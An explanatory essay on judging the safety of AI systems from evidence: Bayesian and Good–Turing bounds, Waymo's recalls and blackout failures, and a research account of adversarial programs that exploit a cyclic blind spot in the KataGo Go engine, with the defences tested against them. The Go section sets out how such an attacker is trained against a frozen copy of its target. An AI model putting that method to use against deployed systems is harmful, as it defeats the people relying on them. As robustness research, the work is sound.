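An assessor could reasonably ignore deaths that other drivers caused, but would have to leave them out of the human benchmark too, which would lower it. Serious crashes have fallen by 95%, but deaths may not have fallen as much. Roughly one in ten of the human drivers' serious crashes in these figures is fatal. Waymo's three serious crashes include fatal ones, so two of them are presumably the crashes that killed people in San Francisco and Tempe. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but if a car avoids most of the crashes it could cause, those that remain will mainly be ones that others cause, and these may be deadlier.

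RAND also estimated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about five billion miles to prove its advantage. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace they would take 25 years to drive five billion.

### Starting from partial knowledge

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but few assessors could defend a full prior for a driverless car. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less than a full prior.

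The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000." Here the confidence, θ, is 80% and the rate, ε, is 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with that statement. The assessor then chooses a less demanding failure rate p, say 1 in 1,000, and looks for the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is at most p after n trials without a failure.

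It is fairly easy to see what the worst prior must look like. The remaining 20% of belief has to sit somewhere above ε. Placed between ε and p, it would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it above p. Placed far above p, it would soon lose its influence, because a clean record quickly rules out very bad systems. A system that fails once in a hundred uses has a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 trials, while one that fails once in a thousand has a 37% chance. The most stubborn doubt therefore lies only just above p. As for the 80%, the worst prior puts all of it exactly at ε, since among the good systems this one is the least likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives the result: confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

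θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The numerator is the probability that the system is good and passes all n trials. The denominator adds the probability that it is bad and still passes them all. With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724 and the denominator is 0.724 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.798, so the probability that the system is good is about 91%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,731 clean trials, compared with 2,995 with no prior.

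Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to deaths on the road. They suppose that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which sets ε, and that the claim is only that the cars are at least as safe, which sets p. With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million. With θ = 0.1 it needs 476 million. The table gives the results for these and other values of θ:

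| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed (ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001) | Miles without a death needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 1,731 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 830 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A weak prior can thus be worse than none, because the method gives the assessor's doubts as much weight as their confidence. The method also never supports a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however long the clean record. An assessor who says only that the failure rate is probably at most 1 in 10,000 gives no reason to believe it is 1 in 100,000.

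The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that mixing up questions leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose a user wants to rely on the system once, so the decision depends on whether the mean failure rate is below 0.001. The user's statement allows a 20% chance that the system always fails, so the worst possible mean before any testing is about 0.2. The prior from the 95% calculation would instead give a mean of 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00028, which would wrongly suggest that the user could rely on the system untested. The user needs 94 clean trials to bring the worst mean below 0.001, far fewer than the 999 needed with the uniform prior, so a well-founded θ helps even more with this decision than with the 95% bound.

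### After a death

Conservative inference requires far more miles once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues take a death rate 20% below that of human drivers and suppose that a fleet has had 43 deaths, about the number expected at that rate over RAND's five billion miles. An assessor with a uniform prior would need about 6.4 billion miles to be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that. Conservative inference with θ = 0.9 requires 79 billion, 12 times as many and 16 times RAND's figure.

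This happens because a failure changes which prior is the worst case. With a clean record, the 90% belief that the car is good helps least when it is placed at a death rate of ε. After a death, it helps least when it is placed on a nearly perfect car, because such a car would almost never kill anyone. Zhao and colleagues let the death rate go as low as 10^−15 per mile, a floor they attribute to unavoidable hardware failures such as a burst tyre. With that floor, each death in their example adds about 1.8 billion miles to the requirement.

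The formula requires about three billion miles for Waymo, given its two deaths, θ = 0.9 and a claim only to match RAND's human rate. That seems too harsh, because other drivers will sometimes kill themselves or someone else by hitting a Waymo, so no taxi in city traffic can have a death rate close to 10^−15. If the assessor also rules out a rate below one hundredth of the human rate, the requirement drops to about 920 million miles.

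Even that may be the wrong fix. If Waymo's cars were 100 times safer than human drivers by RAND's measure, 271.3 million miles would have about a 3% chance of containing even one death. Two deaths are strong evidence that they aren't that safe, at least when the count includes deaths that others caused. An assessor who had put θ at 0.9 should probably conclude that the 90% referred to deaths the car itself causes, and count only those on both sides of the comparison.

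### Where prior confidence comes from

Nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning programs that do most of the driving are correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a separate safety subsystem, which monitors the main system and intervenes if something goes wrong, for instance by stopping the car safely. Its job is simple and may not require machine learning, so engineers can use conventional methods to check the subsystem against a precise list of requirements. The car as a whole could then have a low rate of dangerous failures even if its driving software is too complicated to verify.

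Zhao and colleagues propose estimating θ from records of similar subsystems that passed similar checks. They would take the fraction that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower it to be cautious. Suppose two of 20 such subsystems had a safety fault, so 90% were fault-free. With a uniform prior, the mean probability that the next one is fault-free is 19/22, or about 86%. Lowering θ from 90% to 86% raises the requirement from 69 million to 102 million miles, so the assessor needs a history of more than 20 cases or further evidence, such as simulated driving without failures.

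This is a sensible way to set θ, because it replaces a question that nobody can answer from road tests alone with several that engineers can investigate. But verification shows only that the subsystem meets its requirements, and the requirements may be wrong. One of the worst crashes in the Understanding AI review began when a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A subsystem designed only to stop the car could have worked perfectly and still led to that crash. The history of similar subsystems therefore has to count faults in their requirements, and the subsystem has to cover enough kinds of danger to justify ε.

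### Is θ just a guess?

An obvious objection is that θ is itself a guess, and a company that wants a short test will guess high. At θ = 0.95 no test miles are required, because the company has already assumed what the test was meant to show. If two honest experts set θ at 0.5 and 0.9, the test distances they require will differ by about 200 million miles.

The objection is right that the method can't create confidence from nothing. But it has an advantage over an ordinary prior, because it requires only one openly stated guess and assumes the worst about everything else. A regulator can also use the formula to work out how large θ must be. If a company has 1,000 clean trials and wants to claim a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, when ε is 0.0001, it needs a θ of at least 89%. The regulator can then demand evidence for that figure, preferably from someone the company doesn't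 pay. If the company can't support it, the regulator can instead require the 2,995 clean trials that would justify the claim without a prior.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the following six months. Waymo defends combining the versions by saying that splitting the miles would leave too few for each comparison. This is plainly true for deaths, but having fewer miles is less of an obstacle for injuries than it sounds.

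At the pace of early 2026, a version that stays on the road for a month would drive about 17 million miles and, at Waymo's usual rate, have about 11 injury crashes. The 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate would then be about 1.1 per million miles, still 71% below the human rate. A month without a death would only show that the death rate is below about 180 per billion miles, 16 times RAND's human figure. So a few weeks of driving can show that a version has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but no version stays on the road long enough to show the same for deaths. Waymo's published rates also suggest that its changes have not made injuries more common overall. The rate was 0.71 per million miles up to the end of 2025 and about 0.6 over the next 100 million miles.

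Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death may also force a redesign that makes the company's earlier data obsolete.

To apply an old version's record to a new version, the assessor also needs a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues take an old version with θ = 0.9, meaning 90% confidence that it met the safety goal, that has just completed its required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If φ is 99%, it needs 19 million miles without a death. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor is less confident that the new version is no worse than the old one than they were that the old one met the safety goal.

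Up to a point, more clean miles by the old version make both versions look safer. Beyond that point they stop helping, because the worst case is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not, and each further clean mile makes that case more plausible.

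## Driverless taxis: failures the miles did not reveal

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut, entered floodwater and drove into closed freeway construction zones. The company's low rate of injury crashes did not reveal these failures, because a car can fail in these ways many times without hurting anyone.

### School buses

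Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its cars' failure to do so to two pieces of software that had not caused the problem until they were combined. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, then changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus and make it drive on.

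The first case Waymo knows of, which its monitoring picked up, came on 22 September, about a week after the release had spread. A news report of a car passing a bus in Atlanta on the same day led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open an investigation. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, and inferred that there had probably been earlier incidents. If Waymo is right about the cause, nearly all of those miles were irrelevant to that inference because the cars had driven them before the fault existed.

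Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its software was up to date. The company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and declined to suspend service near schools.

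NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal crash investigators, describes a later incident that happened quite differently. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the bus during the same stop, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people, though those drivers set a low standard.

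In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and counts 19 violations documented by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

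### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had already designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

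They also worked for the first five hours of this outage. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some lights were out by noon, but that requests for confirmation did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Cars then waited at dark intersections for answers, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The 829 cars that entered the affected area also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all of these were at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 of these retrievals.

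*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In June 2025, dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response.

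Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some invented numbers show how suddenly such a failure can occur. Suppose 70 remote workers, about the number that Waymo employs according to The Voice of San Francisco, take two minutes to answer each request, and a car in a blacked-out district drives for five minutes between requests. Together the workers can answer 35 requests a minute, which is enough for about 245 cars. If an outage affects 200 cars, they send about 29 requests a minute and hardly any of them wait, so even ten outages of that size would not reveal the limit. If an outage affects 800 cars, each car gets one answer every 23 minutes and spends about 16 of those minutes standing in the queue.

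The real queue may have been worse than we would estimate by simple arithmetic. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some stalled Waymos were blocking others, so the order in which workers freed the cars mattered. He warns against treating the cars as independent, and speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays compound.

Failures that share a cause or make one another more likely are correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics says that if every pair of n trials has correlation ρ, they tell an assessor as much about the average failure rate as

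n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent trials would. With ρ at only 0.01, the 7,000 crossings are worth about 99. Had all of them gone perfectly, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, not the 0.04% that 7,000 independent crossings would support. Adding more crossings hardly helps, since the formula never gives more than 1/ρ, which here is 100. And for someone who wants to know how the fleet copes when a large part of a city goes dark, the whole afternoon was one trial.

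Failures with a shared cause don't average out across a larger fleet either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar result for software. Its theorem shows that when many AI agents share a model, the cost of a bad update to that model does not average out, however many agents there are.

Stopping to wait for advice was a cautious choice for any single car, but other people may then have to deal with the stopped car. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which first responders had to contact the company or switch off a halted driverless car's automation by hand.

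Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut, but they would probably do little if an earthquake also brought down the wireless network, a possibility Smith raises when discussing local outages. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote worker, the number an outsider would most need to repeat the calculation above.

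### Floods and closed freeways

Unlike the school-bus fault, which arrived with an update, the flood fault seems to have been there much longer, since the recall covers software going back to March 2022. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car in San Antonio came upon a flooded road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into a creek. Waymo had a warning earlier that month, when another of its empty cars was stranded in floodwater in the same city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The company had begun service there only in February.

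Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. While it worked on a final remedy, it kept cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, relying partly on weather alerts. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before any flash-flood alert had gone out. Several Waymos drove into the water, and one carrying a journalist from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) got stuck three times in one trip. The interim measure depended on predicting where water was likely to be, so it did little for a car that met water nobody had forecast. The newspaper asked what a car would do about a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by the next day the company had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that service in San Antonio was already paused.

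The construction-zone fault followed much the same course, except that Waymo's own safety committee was reviewing cases from the start. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and by the end of the month all of its driverless cars had new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one.

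In each of the three recalls, then, Waymo fixed one cause of the failure, and a car later failed in the same way for another reason. Many miles without a failure after a fix are poor evidence that this has stopped happening, since most miles contain no school bus, flood or closed lane. The assessor should instead count encounters with these hazards. Three hundred stops for school buses without a violation would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate per stop, provided the stops are varied enough.

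### From one city to the next

San Antonio also raises the question of how well a good record in one city predicts safety in another. In the IIHS study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but the sample there was small.

An assessor who used only the Phoenix result to predict San Francisco would have expected Waymo to have 24% as many crashes as human drivers. It had 65% as many, or 2.7 times the prediction. Waymo still had fewer crashes than human drivers, but its advantage was smaller than in Phoenix. Some of the gap may come from the human crash data, for instance if drivers in one city report fewer of their crashes to the police.

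The Austin figure may mean very little, although it looks alarming. It would fit, for example, if Waymo had four crashes there and human drivers would have had 3.85 over the same distance. The 95% interval would then run from 72% fewer crashes than humans to 166% more. That range includes the 68% reduction found overall, so Austin might be as good as the other cities or considerably worse than any of them.

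Crash rates from one city probably apply to other cities better than most evidence does, because every city has intersections and inattentive drivers. Rare faults depend more on local conditions. For example, driving in Phoenix's dry months would not have shown how a car behaves on a flooded road, however many miles it covered.

### Carrying evidence over

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to give a car's old record partial weight when its operating conditions change. Assessors often either count the record in full or discard it. In the previous section, the assessor used the same conservative Bayesian inference to ask whether a new version of the software was no worse than the old one, whereas here the car stays the same and the conditions change.

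Their example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short stretch of driving in which the car either fails or doesn't. The assessor makes three statements:

- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- With 90% confidence, it fails no more often in summer than in winter.

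The third statement links the seasons and needs separate evidence. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse (rain, poor visibility, heavy traffic in bad light), compared with 9% of summer ones. As before, the method then takes the worst case for the claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure support this claim as strongly as about 120 such summer scenarios.

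The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, just as an old software version's clean miles eventually stop helping a new one. The three statements determine the limit. They leave a 20% chance that the car is not good enough in summer. The assessor allows only a 10% chance that the car is worse in summer than in winter, so in at least half of that 20%, the car must be just as bad or worse in winter. Clean winter driving makes this case less likely. In the other half, the car could be flawless in winter and bad only in summer, which no winter record can rule out. Even if winter driving ruled out the first half completely, a 10% chance of a bad car would remain beside an 80% chance of a good one, so confidence could never rise above 80/90, or about 89%, without summer driving.

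The example is also favourable because it moves from harder conditions to easier ones, whereas Waymo's move into San Antonio was closer to the opposite. An assessor who left flooded fast roads off the list of adverse scenarios could have compared the two cities' shares of rain, darkness and dense traffic and still been wrong to put a 90% probability on San Antonio being no more dangerous. The method shows how much weight to give a belief that the new place is no more dangerous, but the belief itself has to come from elsewhere, and hazards nobody has thought of are the hardest to allow for.

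### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

There is a way to estimate how common unlisted failures are, at least while conditions hold steady. It comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose wartime work on the German navy's Enigma ciphers The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* retells. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a kind never seen before is

(number of kinds seen exactly once)/(number of failures seen).

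Suppose a taxi fleet has logged 40 incidents. Fourteen were scrapes while parking, nine were blocked driveways, seven were drop-offs on the wrong side of the road and four were collisions with traffic cones. The other six were each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is therefore 6/40, or 15%. Of the next 20 incidents, about three should be of kinds not among these ten.

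A list of known failures can be used to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. If we remove one of the 40 incidents at random, there is a 15% chance that it is one of the six one-offs, in which case none of the remaining 39 is of the same kind. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 15%.

Algebra gives the same result. If pᵢ is the probability that an incident is of kind i, the probability of seeing that kind exactly once in n incidents is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of one-offs, and dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). That sum is the expected probability that an incident will be of a new kind after n − 1 earlier ones. With 40 incidents, using n instead of n − 1 makes little difference.

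The estimate is rough when there are few one-offs. With six, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The estimate also does not measure how bad the new failures will be, and it depends on how the assessor sorts incidents into kinds. Correlated failures make the sorting harder. If the seven cars that drove between the cones on 18 May count as seven sightings, that kind of failure is well known and adds nothing to the estimate. If they count as one event with one cause, the failure is a one-off and raises the estimate. Counting them as one event seems better, for the same reason that the blackout was one trial.

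*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing by treating a tester like an ecologist recording species. The tester runs a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs, and counts each new behaviour as a species. An input that exposes a first error would also be a new species, so the probability of an error can't exceed the probability of discovering something new. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the Good–Turing estimate therefore serves as an upper bound on the remaining risk when a campaign has found no errors. If a million inputs have produced 50 behaviours seen only once, the bound is 50 in a million.

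The rule of three would give a tighter bound here, three in a million. But Good–Turing still works after failures have turned up, and testers can use it to see whether further testing is still finding anything. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) extends this line of work from the tester's next input to the defects that users will encounter.

Forecasting much further ahead is harder. Good and Toulmin's *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* gives a way to estimate how many new species a second sample will contain, but the estimate is generally useless once that sample is more than twice the size of the first. A correction extends this limit to about five times. A company therefore can't use its first hundred million miles to predict how many new kinds of failure will appear in its next billion.

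All of this assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones. Böhme's bound covers only errors that the fuzzer could eventually trigger, and users may supply inputs that it could not generate. A fleet in Phoenix could log 400 incidents with no one-offs and get an estimate of zero. That estimate might be nearly right for Phoenix, but it would not have covered floods in San Antonio or a fault introduced by the next software release.

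One remedy is to start a new tally for each city and each major release. The first incident in a new city is then a one-off, so the estimate starts at 100% and falls only as kinds of incident recur. This fairly reflects how little the operator knows at that point, but it discards any information that carries over from elsewhere. It also gives no protection against deliberately caused failures, since an adversary can look for a kind that is not yet in any tally.

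## Go programs: a hidden weakness in a superhuman player

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Its creator, David Wu, released it in 2019, and professionals and amateurs have used it ever since to practise and to analyse their games. In 2022 a group of researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. It exploited a weakness that three years of public use and millions of training games had not exposed.

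### How the attack worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, it also searches by playing out possible continuations and applying the network to the resulting positions. More search steps make it stronger, and with 4,096 steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

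KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues had their attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on the attacker's moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can do this without seeing its internal workings. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

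A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. After only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is a day of computing on one chip, here an Nvidia V100), it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

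The researchers repeated the process against the repaired program, and the second attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

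Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because it shows that the attacker wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by being a stronger player.

### The cyclic weakness

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large chain of stones that loops back on itself around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo could easily keep the chain safe by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would almost every time, but it doesn't, and the attacker captures the whole chain. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

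Nobody is entirely sure why KataGo misjudges groups that form a loop. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu points to a rule of thumb about "eyes", the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. If the opponent controls two or more of the four corners around an eye, the eye is usually false and gives no protection. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for some loops. Loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and misjudges them. Self-play was also a poor way to find the mistake, because an opponent that makes the same mistake doesn't steer towards positions that exploit it.

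People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs.

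### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences on networks from 2023 and 2024. For each defence, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program, because stopping only the old attacker is weak evidence of robustness.

The first defence was a change to KataGo's own training. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues gave it another 1,155 GPU-days of training, and it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network trained this way. Tseng and colleagues also beat later networks, mostly with larger or differently shaped loops. One of their attackers exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones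 and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back.

The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the defender partly on games against the latest attacker (18% of the total) and then trained the attacker to beat the improved defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. To attack the final defender, the researchers trained the ninth attacker for longer and trained another from an early checkpoint that had taken no part in the arms race. The latter won 81% of games at 512 search steps, many more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Its training used less than 5% as much compute as the defender's.

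The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost to cyclic attacks. Self-play training therefore remains a likely cause, though a deeper transformer might do better.

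| Defender | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone gift) | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
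| After nine rounds, ninth attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, so a user who could run more search would have been fairly safe from it, though not from the ninth attacker. The 5% figure also makes the attacker look slightly more efficient than it was, because most of the defender's computing went into learning to play Go. The nine rounds took about 6,600 GPU-days, mostly to train attackers, and the new attacker took 1,401, or about a fifth of that.

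### KataGo in 2026

These results are for programs more than two years old. By July 2026 volunteers had contributed about 95 million training games, according to KataGo's training site, and much stronger networks had appeared that spring. On 29 July KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers, and in late August they began moving self-play to transformers.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Loops vary in size, in the number and kind of eyes, and in how they interact with other groups, so the network will probably still misevaluate some combination it hasn't encountered.

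No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks. The switch to transformers may help them resist attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining transformers with the earlier design cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. But that test used 24 games from the original attacker, which KataGo's first repair had also stopped.

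KataGo's results against strong players don't settle the matter either. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a head start of two stones (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In the deciding game, Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won it with ordinary good play, avoiding fights and securing territory. His result is some evidence of how strong KataGo is, whereas the nine-stone win by Pelrine, a much weaker player, is almost none.

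### Average case and worst case

A failure rate is an average over the situations a system meets. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all uses, and the system fails in it with probability fᵢ, the failure rate is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

An adversary who can choose the situation gets the largest fᵢ instead of the average. The average limits fᵢ for common situations, because no single term can be larger than the sum, so fᵢ is at most the overall failure rate divided by wᵢ. If a system fails in 0.1% of uses, it can fail at most 1% of the time in a situation that makes up a tenth of them. But for a situation that comes up once in a million uses, the same calculation gives a limit of 1,000. A failure rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the system could fail every time in that situation.

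Every opponent in Go tries to win, and Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected this to make it unusually hard to exploit. But ordinary opponents try to win by playing well, which limits them to a small part of what the rules allow. The gap between average and worst-case performance may also widen as games get more complicated. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an adversary that removes some of a self-trained program's available moves. In one family of simplified poker games, its advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

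### An argument against trust

One can argue from this gap that unknown vulnerabilities prevent rational trust. Tests sample ordinary inputs, but an adversary picks the worst one. So wherever an adversary might appear, people can't use test results to determine how often the system will fail, and they can't know whether their trust matches its trustworthiness.

Suppose a user's stakes make a failure rate of 0.5% tolerable, by the reliance threshold. Careful testing has shown that ordinary failures occur in 0.1% of uses. The system may also have a weakness, and if it does, attackers will exploit it in 1% of uses. If q is the probability that there is a weakness, the expected failure rate is

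0.1% + q × 1%.

The user should rely on the system only if q is below 40%. The total is 0.2% when q is 10%, and 1% when q is 90%. More testing of the usual kind would refine the 0.1% estimate, but the decision depends on q, which nobody can estimate well.

The argument doesn't apply to every choice. If the user could tolerate a 2% failure rate, q wouldn't matter, because the total would be 1.1% even if the weakness were certain to exist. Nor would q matter if the only alternative were a person who fails in 1.5% of uses. The decision depends on q when the tolerable rate, or the alternative's failure rate, is between 0.1% and 1.1%. That range widens if attackers strike more often.

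### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian will reply that nobody needs to know q. An assessor who thinks a weakness is as likely as not should set q at 50%, which gives an expected failure rate of 0.6%, and decline to use the system. A user who refuses to choose a number must still decide whether to rely on the system, and either decision implies a view about whether q is above 40%.

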